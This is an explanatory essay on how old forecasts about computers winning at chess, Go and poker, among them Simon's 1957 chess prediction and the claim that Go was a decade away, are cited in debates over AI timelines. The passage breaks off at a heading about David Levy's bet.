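# How past forecasts about chess, Go and poker are cited in debates over AI timelines

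## What is the dispute over past game forecasts?

AI researchers have measured their progress with games since the 1950s, and people have forecast when computers would win at them for about as long. People now cite those old forecasts in debates over when AI will match or exceed humans across most kinds of work. A forecast of that date is an *AI timeline*. A timeline is short if the predicted date is soon, and long if it is decades away or more. Nobody can fully check AI timelines yet, but programs have already beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, so anyone can compare the old game forecasts with what happened.

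Two examples come up often. One is Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made it in a November 1957 banquet talk that became Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It took almost forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Van den Herik (2018) recounts in *Computer chess* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already mocking the prediction in 1965, with two years to go and no program able to play even amateur chess.

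Go, by contrast, is cited as a case where AI succeeded earlier than forecast. In January 2016 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at Go, an East Asian board game. People had thought this was at least a decade away, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. Two months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) still says, in *From games to biology and beyond*, that the win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. It is harder to establish how many experts thought so.

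Simon's was a *too-early forecast*, meaning that the predicted date came before the milestone. The Go forecast was a *too-late forecast*, because the milestone came before the predicted date. People often call these errors optimistic and pessimistic, which is confusing when the speaker doesn't want the milestone to happen. Those who expect general AI late tend to quote Simon's forecast, while those who expect it soon tend to quote the Go forecast.

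Written out in steps, the argument from chess is:

1. Experts forecast that a computer would win at chess much sooner than one did.
2. People who forecast general AI today err in the same direction.
3. So general AI will probably come later than they say, and short timelines deserve a discount.

The argument from Go turns this around:

1. Experts forecast that a computer would need much longer to win at Go than it did.
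2. People who forecast general AI today err in the same direction.
3. So general AI will probably come sooner than they say, and long timelines deserve a discount.

People do make this argument, whether or not they cite the games. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered the view that because AI has a history of over-hype, today's projections are probably too optimistic. The research group AI Impacts judges that AI timelines are likely to be too early by something like decades. It attributes less than ten years of the difference to people volunteering a forecast instead of answering a survey, and about twenty years to groups that attract optimists.

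On the other side, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI capabilities have surprised experts for over a decade. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most had predicted slower progress. Todd's starkest example is a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved math problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

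Correcting for either kind of error changes the forecast a lot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A ten-year correction would move that date to 2057 if the past game forecast used for comparison was too early, or to 2037 if it was too late.

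Step 2 is the only difficult step. Inferring it from a single old forecast requires assuming that errors about AI consistently run in the same direction and that the widely quoted forecast was typical.

Forecasts for chess were too early and those for Go were too late, so they can't both represent the general rule. One possible explanation is that experts' forecasts were too early in the 1950s and 1960s and have been too late since. There is some support for this. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the field had learned from its earlier failures.

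But even the evidence from the last two years is mixed. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress through 2027. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, which they later revised to about 75%. So the scenario predicted progress too early over much the same months in which Todd found that most other forecasters predicted it too late. The results also depend on what is measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work.

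A failed forecast can also be cited as a reason for uncertainty rather than for longer or shorter timelines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites another of Simon's predictions, from 1960, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The paper concludes that forecasting technology is hard, so a broad range of timelines remains plausible, including short ones.

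The assumption that the quoted cases are typical also looks doubtful. Simon was unusual even in his own day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the early hype to a few prominent voices and notes that others, such as the mathematician Claude Shannon, were considerably more cautious. The forecasts that survive in print are also a skewed sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one writer had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search of different social circles might have found quite different forecasts.

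*Selective citation* means quoting the past forecasts that suit a conclusion and leaving out comparable ones that don't, whether or not on purpose. An online course appendix called *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* starts with Simon's chess forecast and goes on to others that predicted progress too early. The list fits its title and works well enough as a set of cautionary tales, but it can't show that forecasts *usually* err in that direction, because it leaves out those that predicted progress too late. One such forecast was about chess. Van den Herik relates that in 1986, eleven years before a computer beat the world champion, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, known for studying how chess masters think, held that this could never happen because nobody could program intuition.

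### When the programs won

To measure how wrong a forecast was, we need to know when the event it predicted happened. A *game milestone* is the first time a program beats the best human players of a game under stated match conditions. Chess players can see the whole board and typically have about 35 legal moves to choose from. Go players can also see the whole board, but it is larger, and they have about 250 legal moves. Poker players bet without seeing their opponents' hidden cards, so a program has to cope with missing information and bluffing.

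| Date | Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Garry Kasparov, world chess champion | Won 3½–2½ |
| October 2015 (announced January 2016) | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Fan Hui, European Go champion | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind) | Lee Sedol, among the world's top Go players | Won 4–1 |
| January 2017 | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University) | Four professionals, at two-player no-limit poker | Won |
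| 2019 | Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook) | Professionals, at six-player no-limit poker | Won |

The phrase "under stated match conditions" affects which date counts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a single game in February 1996, but Kasparov won that match 4–2. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, says that in 1997 the machine became the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a *match* under standard tournament controls. Counting single games gives 1996 instead, but the difference hardly matters for a forecast that missed by thirty years.

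The choice matters more for Go. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to 9, so his match doesn't meet the definition of a game milestone. Silver and colleagues nonetheless attached their "decade" to that match, while Hassabis attaches it to beating a world champion. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) instead says experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years off, "let alone beating the world's strongest players". Anyone who thought a first win over a professional was ten years away presumably expected a win over Lee Sedol to take even longer, and so was more wrong than the slogan implies. March 2016 is the usual and sensible date, though a strict reader could choose 2017, when AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

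### Dates, strength and match odds

People also tend to run together three kinds of forecast that can go wrong in quite different ways.

A *date forecast* gives the time when a milestone will arrive, and its error is measured in years. Simon's forecast was one, and so was the forecast that Go was "at least a decade away". Each is one side's favourite example, and each was worded so that it could be wrong in only one direction. Simon's "within ten years" set a latest date. He would have been right if a computer had won the title in 1960, so his forecast could fail only by being too early. The Go forecast set an earliest date and could fail only by being too late.

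A *strength forecast* gives how well programs will play at some future date, and its error comes in rating points or ranks. Chess players have long used the Elo rating system, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. If one player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A rating lead of 230 points gives an expected score of 79%, the figure that Silver and colleagues use for Go. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the top chess program of 2024 was rated 3643, while the highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. That lead of 761 points gives an expected score of 98.8%.

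Chess ratings gave forecasters an accepted measure of performance to predict. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggests that most attempts to forecast AI may have gone badly because their targets were much vaguer.

*Trend extrapolation* can turn a strength forecast into a date forecast by extending a measured record, such as program ratings by year, until it reaches the level of the best humans. Someone who understands the state of a field quite well can still get the date badly wrong, because small errors in the yearly rate of progress add up. Suppose a program is 400 points below the champion and has been gaining 40 points a year. If that trend continues, it will catch up in ten years. If it gains 80 points a year instead, it will catch up in five. The forecast of its strength after one year would then be off by only 40 points, but the forecast of the date would be off by five years.

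The third kind is *the odds on a single scheduled match*. The date is fixed, so the only question is who wins. That depends on the players' strength and the length of the match. In Go, where draws are very rare, a player who wins 79% of games against an opponent will win a best-of-five match about 93% of the time, if the games are independent. The weaker player still wins the match about 7% of the time, so a program could in principle reach a milestone somewhat before it is the stronger player.

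Kasparov and Deep Blue were level at 2½–2½ before the sixth and last game of their 1997 match. Had Kasparov won that game, the first computer victory in a match against a world champion would have come later, perhaps much later, since IBM never let Deep Blue play again. Kasparov drew a match with another program, Deep Junior, in 2003. A forecaster who made Kasparov a slight favourite in May 1997 got the result wrong but had not badly misjudged the state of computer chess.

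Someone can expect a program to lose its next match and still expect it to win soon. If a forecaster gives the program a 30% chance this year and the same again next year, they would bet on the human both times. Yet they would also think the program more likely than not to win at least one of the two matches, since the chance of that is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Many people wrongly predicted that Lee Sedol would win his match in March 2016, but it doesn't follow that they thought a program's victory at Go was ten years away.

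## Who cites which game forecasts, and to prove what?

The claim that experts thought Go was a decade away spread within a day of DeepMind's announcement. On January 28, 2016, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published several researchers' reactions to AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, Conn (2016) quotes Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute: "many experts were not expecting AI to crack Go in the next decade". Conn goes further than Krakovna and claims that "most AI researchers" had expected to wait close to a decade for a program to beat some of the best players.

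Neither Krakovna nor Conn named any of these experts or cited a survey. Conn's version also describes an event that hadn't happened yet, since Fan Hui was not one of the best players.

In the article, the forecast served to show how big an achievement this was, much as it did in DeepMind's own paper. Nobody in the article used it to argue about when general AI would arrive. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had not expected the result so soon either, thought the methods might work well outside games. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was more careful. He pointed out that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui, but said he couldn't confidently predict that humans would stay ahead for much longer, since Fan Hui hadn't won a game.

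In *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called AlphaGo's wins "one of the more unexpected events in AI history". Compared with earlier accounts, his extended the mistaken forecast to everyone but shortened the expected wait to "a few more years". He used the example to argue that recorded probabilities let people measure such surprises.

Hassabis again cited "many experts" and "a decade" in the anniversary post of March 2026, still without naming any of the experts. The post moves from Go to protein structures and mathematics, and ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's "ultimate goal", which Hassabis places "on the horizon". It also quotes Lee Sedol as saying AlphaGo proved that the AI era was not in the distant future. A reader could easily infer that experts are wrong about AGI because they were wrong about Go, though Hassabis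 never argues this. In 2026, he forecast AGI for around 2030, give or take a year, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a web archive of AI predictions.

A more direct argument for short timelines came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI. On January 27, 2016, he wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained. He said AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or robotic cars. He then quoted DeepMind's description of AlphaGo, whose neural networks could play Go well without looking ahead. That part of his argument is about how AlphaGo won and doesn't depend on any forecast about Go.

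### Citing forecasts that came too early

People who expect slower progress lean on chess less than one might think. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is a good example. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that AI goes through repeated cycles of overconfidence and disappointment, and quotes three early predictions as evidence:

- Simon's, from 1960, that machines would do any human work within twenty years
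- Claude Shannon's, from 1961, that something not far from a science-fiction robot would emerge within 10 or 15 years
- Marvin Minsky's, from 1967, that the problems of creating AI would be largely solved "within a generation"

Mitchell does not include Simon's chess prediction. The three forecasts that do appear are all about something close to general AI, so they suit Mitchell's conclusion better than a forecast about a board game would.

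In the paper, Mitchell uses chess and Go to argue that people wrongly assume whatever is hard for humans must be hard for machines. Both games turned out to be easier for machines than walking down a crowded sidewalk. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked for whom, and borrowed the psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades, which is easy for people but was far beyond any AI at the time. She also warns against treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general AI, as people did with Deep Blue.

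If Mitchell is right about this, games are a poor guide to general AI, which weakens the arguments from Go and chess equally. Neither an early win over a Go champion nor Simon's error about chess would be good evidence of when AI will do everything else.

Some of Mitchell's own examples are now out of date. The abstract lists "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to develop than expected, but ChatGPT was released the following year.

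Shannon has been counted among the overconfident, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents him as one of the cautious voices of the period. He may well have been both, at different times or about different things. Writers can quote him as an optimist or a sceptic, depending on which they need.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been collecting overblown predictions for decades, and his older examples aren't about games either. In *AI: great expectations*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, Brooks (1988) recalled that in 1949 Edmund Berkeley had imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. He also recalled a Stanford professor's 1962 prediction that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English.

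Brooks republished the column in 2025 and checked its claims. Two of Berkeley's three machines now exist. The professor was Bernard Widrow, who had written that people would teach the new machine in "the language of men" instead of programming it, and had planned to build a bigger one within a year. The passage that Brooks thinks he must have had in mind doesn't mention English or say that programming would be obsolete in a year. Brooks admitted "overstating the things that I said he was overstating". He still thinks Widrow's claims were wildly overblown, since it took decades of research and more than a billion times as many adjustable connections to make anything like them true.

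He also cites errors in both directions. In the 2025 commentary he invokes Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. That describes Berkeley's case fairly well, but it's hard to use as a correction because the short run has no defined end.

Simon's chess forecast appears mostly in histories and lists. Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Simon's 1957 talk to show that over-optimism was widespread in the early days of AI, a modest conclusion limited to that period. Other people cite the forecast just because it's a good story. In October 1997, five months after Deep Blue's victory, someone copied *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* from a lecturer's teaching notes and posted it to a mailing list. The poster thought it was "useful and fun" to look back at old predictions when list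 members were making so many new ones.

Some sceptics concede that doubts about AI's ability at games were mistaken. In one online exchange about whether doubts about AI tend to prove wrong, a sceptic accepted that this might be so for chess, Go and StarCraft, but said the optimists had been wrong about useful work like driving cars or replacing people on assembly lines. On this view, the game forecasts were too pessimistic and the practical ones too optimistic, so it matters a lot whether general AI is more like the games or the practical work.

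### What odds did forecasters give AlphaGo?

One dispute shows how hard it is to cite even a recent forecast correctly. In September 2021 Yudkowsky had a long written discussion with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who also work on AI risk, about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Christiano put a lot of trust in trend extrapolation. Yudkowsky thought that events surprise people who reason this way, and gave AlphaGo as one example. He recalled that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He hadn't disagreed at the time, but as the match approached he became nervous and suggested to a friend that they buy their way out of a bet on it.

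Christiano thought AlphaGo was much closer to trend than Yudkowsky did. He said that DeepMind's marketing could always "find an expert who makes a really bad forecast", and that this shouldn't count for much. Christiano, who offered to bet on almost anything, was most annoyed that Yudkowsky claimed a track record against "people like me" without offering predictions that anyone could check.

Yudkowsky replied, reasonably, to the point about trends that anyone can look back afterwards and find a trend line that fits what happened. He asked whether Christiano had said *before* the match that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano went to search his old comments for mentions of Go.

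After the transcript was published, a reader looked up the odds on two forecasting sites and concluded that Yudkowsky's statement was false. On Good Judgment Open, the probability of AlphaGo winning was 65% on March 8, 2016, the day before the first game, and had been fairly stable since early February. On Metaculus, it was 64%. Someone else added that if the forecasters had been right and Yudkowsky had remembered them as wrong, the episode counted slightly in *favour* of superforecasters.

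Yudkowsky answered that both sites were open to everyone, and that he had meant superforecasters. He was surprised that his memory could be so bad about something he had bet his own money on. As an example, he linked to a discussion he thought he might have read at the time, though he said this could also be a false memory.

The discussion, on Good Judgment Open, does feature a superforecaster who was even more doubtful than Yudkowsky remembered, starting at 10% and then going down to 5%. The reasons are worth reading, because they weren't stupid:

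- Fan Hui would be very lucky to win one in ten games against Lee Sedol, yet had apparently taken two games off AlphaGo. (The official match was 5–0, so these must have been informal games.)
- Myungwan Kim, whose expert commentary on the games the forecaster had watched, thought AlphaGo had trouble timing its moves. He also thought that it would stop improving if it mostly played against itself.
- Chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, and AlphaGo had about five months.

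The last of these is an argument from chess to Go, and it made the forecast worse. Another user objected that DeepMind had chosen the date and put up a million-dollar prize, which would be odd if it expected to lose. The superforecaster didn't want to read too much into that. When one user mentioned that other people had forecast 60% or more, the superforecaster told that user not to move their forecast toward the 5%, citing the superforecaster's own "awful" scores since the New Year.

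Yudkowsky was right that at least one superforecaster had been very pessimistic about AlphaGo. But nobody in the dispute produced an average for superforecasters as a group, which he needed to support his claim. The 20% figure is still based on memory, unlike the 65% and 64% figures, which are on record.

An earlier forecast better supports Yudkowsky's broader point. The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* opened on December 22, 2015, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's October win over Fan Hui. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast was 30% before the announcement and 90% afterwards. It didn't go higher partly because people disagreed about whether the Fan Hui match counted.

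| When | Event | Forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Fan Hui news | A program beats a Go professional in 2016 (Metaculus) | 30% | Yes |
| After the Fan Hui news | The same | 90% | Yes |
| March 8, 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (Good Judgment Open) | 65% | Yes |
| Before the match | The same (Metaculus) | 64% | Yes |
| Before the match | The same (one superforecaster) | 10%, then 5% | Yes |
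| After AlphaGo won the first two games | Lee Sedol wins at least one of the other three (Metaculus) | 25% | Yes |

The Fan Hui result was clearly the larger surprise. Yudkowsky's defenders said so in the comments, arguing that it made little difference which match he had misremembered. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky had said that most of his shock came from the first win, though he wrongly recalled Fan Hui, a 2-dan, as a "high-dan pro".

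But 30% is a strange number to cite as a failure, because the question covered only 2016. Someone who expected a breakthrough within three or four years could easily have given 30% to the first year, as one commenter roughly pointed out. Metaculus users were a small, self-selected group (131 people had answered by the end), and beating any professional is a lower bar than beating Lee Sedol. Still, their forecast fits "a few more years" much better than "a decade".

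The last row of the table shows the crowd erring the other way, by expecting slightly too much from AI. After Lee Sedol had lost two games, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* stood at 25%, which implies about a 9% chance in each game if the games were independent and equally hard. He won the fourth game. An event with a 25% chance happens a quarter of the time, so the error was small, but people cite this same match as evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

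### Lists of failed predictions

The people in these examples mostly seem to believe what they say, and citations can be lopsided without anyone being dishonest. Simon's chess forecast was one of four that he and Newell made together. The others were about mathematics, music and psychology, and it is debatable whether some of them came true. People retell the chess forecast because it has a deadline, a famous loser and a result that nobody disputes. Accurate forecasts, such as the crowd's 65% for AlphaGo before it won, are retold less because they make duller stories.

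Lists of failed predictions make the imbalance worse. Boys Who Cried AI is an initiative by Patrick Grady, according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*. Grady's stated purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication", though the name does rather suggest that the predictors raised false alarms. (In the fable, the wolf comes in the end.)

Boys Who Cried AI sets out its entry rules in *Methodology & scope*. A prediction must come from someone with an identifiable role in AI, name a year or a short window, and have a traceable source. It is listed as "open" if its date is still to come, or "closed" if events have publicly falsified it or the predictor has retracted it. There is no category for predictions that came true. The rules also exclude most forecasts that put a milestone too late, such as de Groot's claim that a computer would never beat the world chess champion,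 which doesn't name a year.

In a version of Boys Who Cried AI with 34 entries, 20 are closed, and all 20 predicted something too early. The first is Simon and Newell's chess forecast, filed under "AGI", although the archive is supposed to cover general AI, superintelligence and large effects on jobs and society. If a chess forecast belongs there, there seems to be little reason to leave out forecasts that game milestones would come much later than they did.

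Judging a prediction also requires deciding which date it named. The archive lists the roboticist Hans Moravec as having wrongly predicted computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. In his 1988 book, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to have it by 2030. Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about Moravec. Yudkowsky took 2010 to be the date that mattered, whereas Christiano thought Moravec meant something closer to 2030. On Christiano's reading, this is an *unresolved forecast*, which nobody can score yet because neither its date nor the milestone has arrived, so it shouldn't be listed as a failure.

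Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a web timeline from August 2026, also marks the exceptions. One of its several versions covers 23 people and has a single too-pessimistic entry, for Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers couldn't play competent chess and then lost to one in 1967. Keenable calls this counterexample "instructive". Another version has 44 statements, of which Keenable counts two as too pessimistic, Dreyfus's and Brooks's prediction that the press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era by 2020.

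The list's two overly pessimistic forecasts out of 44 don't show that under 5% of AI forecasts err on the pessimistic side. A claim normally qualifies for the list only if it had a deadline that passed unmet. "Computers can't do this" has no deadline, so the compiler had to make an exception to include Dreyfus.

The count of two too-late forecasts also looks wrong. The list includes David Levy, a chess master who bet that no computer would beat him. According to Keenable's notes, he won his original bet and is listed because he lost later extensions of it. A computer beat him sooner than he had bet, so his forecast was also too late and the count should be at least three.

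Brooks is also an odd choice for the pessimist. He looks like one in a list that includes only one of his predictions, but he has published dated predictions since 2018 and grades them every January. In 2026, according to a column in the Arizona Daily Star, he found that they had held up pretty well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic".

Better rules wouldn't completely fix lists like these, because a forecast that is too early is proved wrong when its date passes, while one that is too late is proved wrong only when the milestone arrives. Suppose that in 2000 a hundred people forecast when AI would match humans across most kinds of work. Ten say 2020, ninety say 2100, and the true answer turns out to be 2035. In 2026, a complete list of the failed forecasts would contain only the ten that were too early. The other ninety, which were off by 65 years, wouldn't appear until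 2035.

General AI has not arrived yet, so every forecast of it that has clearly failed was too early. That would be so whether forecasters were mostly too optimistic or mostly too pessimistic. When a milestone does arrive, it refutes the forecasts that were too late. The forecasts that AlphaGo refuted in 2016 were all of this kind, since forecasts that a computer would win at Go by 2000 had failed years earlier and no longer drew attention. Games are useful here because their milestones are in the past, so anyone who looks for both kinds of error can find them.

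The obvious remedy is to record every forecast and grade them all. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this since 2018. Its authors have made 78 public predictions and graded 69 of them, with half credit for those that were partly right. They grade their own predictions, which isn't ideal, but they publish a reason for each grade, so readers can point out any they think are too generous.

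## Were chess forecasts too optimistic?

Simon gave his talk on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell had written it together, and joked in the published abstract, borrowing from Genesis, that the voice was Jacob's but the hands were Esau's. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
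2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

The words "within ten years" appear in all four, so the date was a deliberate part of each prediction.

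The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Simon's reasons at length. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that could prove theorems. A computer in Illinois was composing counterpoint, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon thought these programs showed that researchers had begun to understand *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that let people try a few promising options instead of all of them. If computers could use heuristics too, he reasoned, intuition and learning were no longer unique to humans. He warned the audience, however, that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

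The forecast that a program would win the world title rested on thin evidence. A program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner in 1956, on a six-by-six board. No program had a rating, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Two years before the talk, Newell himself had surveyed the methods a chess program might use and found them so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work.

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who introduced dynamic programming and worked in the audience's own field, was unimpressed by the talk. In a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal that printed it, Bellman (1958) offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He was presumably being sarcastic, since Simon and Newell (1958), in their own *Letter to the Editor*, understood him to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

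Computers in 1967 played too weakly to become world chess champion, even if the rules had let them compete. According to van den Herik, the program Mac Hack Six entered a local tournament that February, the first non-human to do so. It scored half a point from five games and earned a rating of 1243, which is weak even for a club player. A strict reader might still call Simon's prediction void because of its clause about the rules, since the world chess federation never let computers compete for its title.

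### Dreyfus's attack

In December 1965, two years before the forecast's deadline, Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the record of computer chess for the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell had also worked. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he called that history a model for studying "the production of intellectual smog". Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, though they had not finished debugging it. The program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

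Claims about chess machines had meanwhile grown. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that they could answer the moves of a master game with textbook replies into the middle game. A Soviet researcher called Simon's ten-year estimate conservative. Claims related to the theorem prediction grew too. A reviewer praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was already credited to Pappus, around 300 AD.

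Dreyfus thought that AI repeatedly had dramatic early success and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He wrote that no program could yet "play even amateur chess". He hoped the field would meet in November 1967, on the tenth anniversary of the talk, to compare its vision with reality.

Dreyfus was right that Simon's forecast would miss its date, and unlike most people who cite the forecast, he said so before the deadline. His account of the programs was a little harsh, since he himself quotes a verdict that IBM's 1957 program had played two "passable amateur games". The account also went out of date quickly. Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT, began writing Mac Hack Six eleven months after the paper appeared. In 1967 the MIT researcher Seymour Papert invited Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost in 37 moves.

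Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess described the programs of 1965 and didn't predict anything about later ones. His loss to a computer in 1967 therefore didn't refute it, though people retell the game as the sceptic's comeuppance. Even Papert, a critic of Dreyfus, said the result showed only that Dreyfus wasn't good at chess. Papert also drafted a long reply to him, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties. The computer's win over Dreyfus didn't bring computers any closer to meeting Simon's deadline.

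### Why chess took forty years

Computers became the best chess players mostly by examining far more positions. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Over forty years, that increase averages a doubling about every 21 months. To happen within the ten years Simon predicted, it would have required a doubling about every five months.

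Published speeds show the later part of chess programs' progress. The best programs of the late 1970s examined about 4,000 positions a second. Belle, built at Bell Labs, reached master strength in 1983 at 160,000 positions a second. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue built by students at Carnegie Mellon University, played at grandmaster level in 1988 at 700,000. In 1997, Deep Blue could examine 200 million.

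New ideas arrived much more slowly. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, found in a June 1989 draft, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, that most strong programs still relied mainly on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s. The best results since then had come from attention to detail and more powerful hardware. This annoyed him because he thought people searched possible moves thousands or even millions of times more efficiently than programs did.

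McCarthy also blamed funding problems, because chess looked frivolous to the agencies that paid for research. A manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, once agreed to support a student's thesis on chess positions but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's help. IBM had a chess program in the 1950s but then dropped AI altogether in what McCarthy called a "purge", which he dated to 1959. Simon had based his forecast partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", but IBM, one of the main groups, stopped soon afterwards.

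What we can learn from Simon's forecast depends on why it was wrong. If he misjudged how hard chess was, his error is evidence of how well experts judge difficulty. If he wrongly assumed that researchers would find a clever shortcut, or that companies would keep paying them to look for one, his error is relevant only to forecasts that make the same assumptions. The evidence suggests that his main mistake was expecting researchers to find a shortcut.

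### Was it "a highly successful exercise in futurology"?

Simon never apologised for his predictions. Stewart (1994), who interviewed him for the magazine *Omni* three years before Deep Blue's victory, found him "unrepentant about his many past pronouncements". In September 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons.

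He didn't explain in the email what made them successful. He may have cared more about what would happen than when. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he acknowledged being off by a factor of four. He deserves some credit for predicting in 1957 that a computer would become the best chess player in the world, because serious people were still denying it thirty years later. But someone who had said "eventually" would deserve the same credit. The forecast was bold because it gave a ten-year deadline, which turned out to be wrong.

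Another possible defence is that the forecast helped the field. On the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, someone who often discussed the prediction with Simon recalls that he always argued such predictions mattered because they galvanized researchers towards important goals. If they did, the talk would have succeeded as a speech, and that would be a reason to treat such statements as targets rather than forecasts when measuring how accurate experts are.

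The other three predictions don't improve the overall record either. Eight years into the ten-year forecast, Dreyfus judged that computers were still "a long way" from proving an important new theorem. Whether the music prediction came true depends on which critics one asks. Simon said in 1957 that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so the standard may have been low.

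On psychology, Simon held that a program simulating human thought *is* a psychological theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein observe that almost anyone else would find this a bold claim. By 1967, most psychologists had not started writing their theories as programs. Conversable Economist's version of the prediction ends at "or of qualitative statements" and omits the words about computer programs. This makes it much easier to fulfil, because most theories in psychology were already qualitative statements.

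Simon's reasons for his forecast were about heuristics, and he didn't accept that Deep Blue had won by speed alone. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives a grandmaster's view of the match and a separate one by Simon and Toshinori Munakata, both computer scientists. Simon and Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue was only about twice as fast in 1997 as when it lost to Kasparov in 1996. It had to consider four or five replies at each move on average, so doubling its speed let it look ahead at most half a move further. Yet grandmasters saw a clear change in how it played. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge, such as recognising types of position and weighing the pieces differently in each.

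The argument is good for that one year, and van den Herik agrees that the hardware stayed much the same while grandmasters did more of the training. But it is weaker for the other thirty-nine years. By Simon and Munakata's own figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for a move, while a strong human almost certainly looks at no more than 1,000. They also wrote that its strategy was "not meant to imitate a human". The machine promised in the 1957 talk was supposed to use people's rules of thumb to avoid that kind of search.

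### The bet with David Levy

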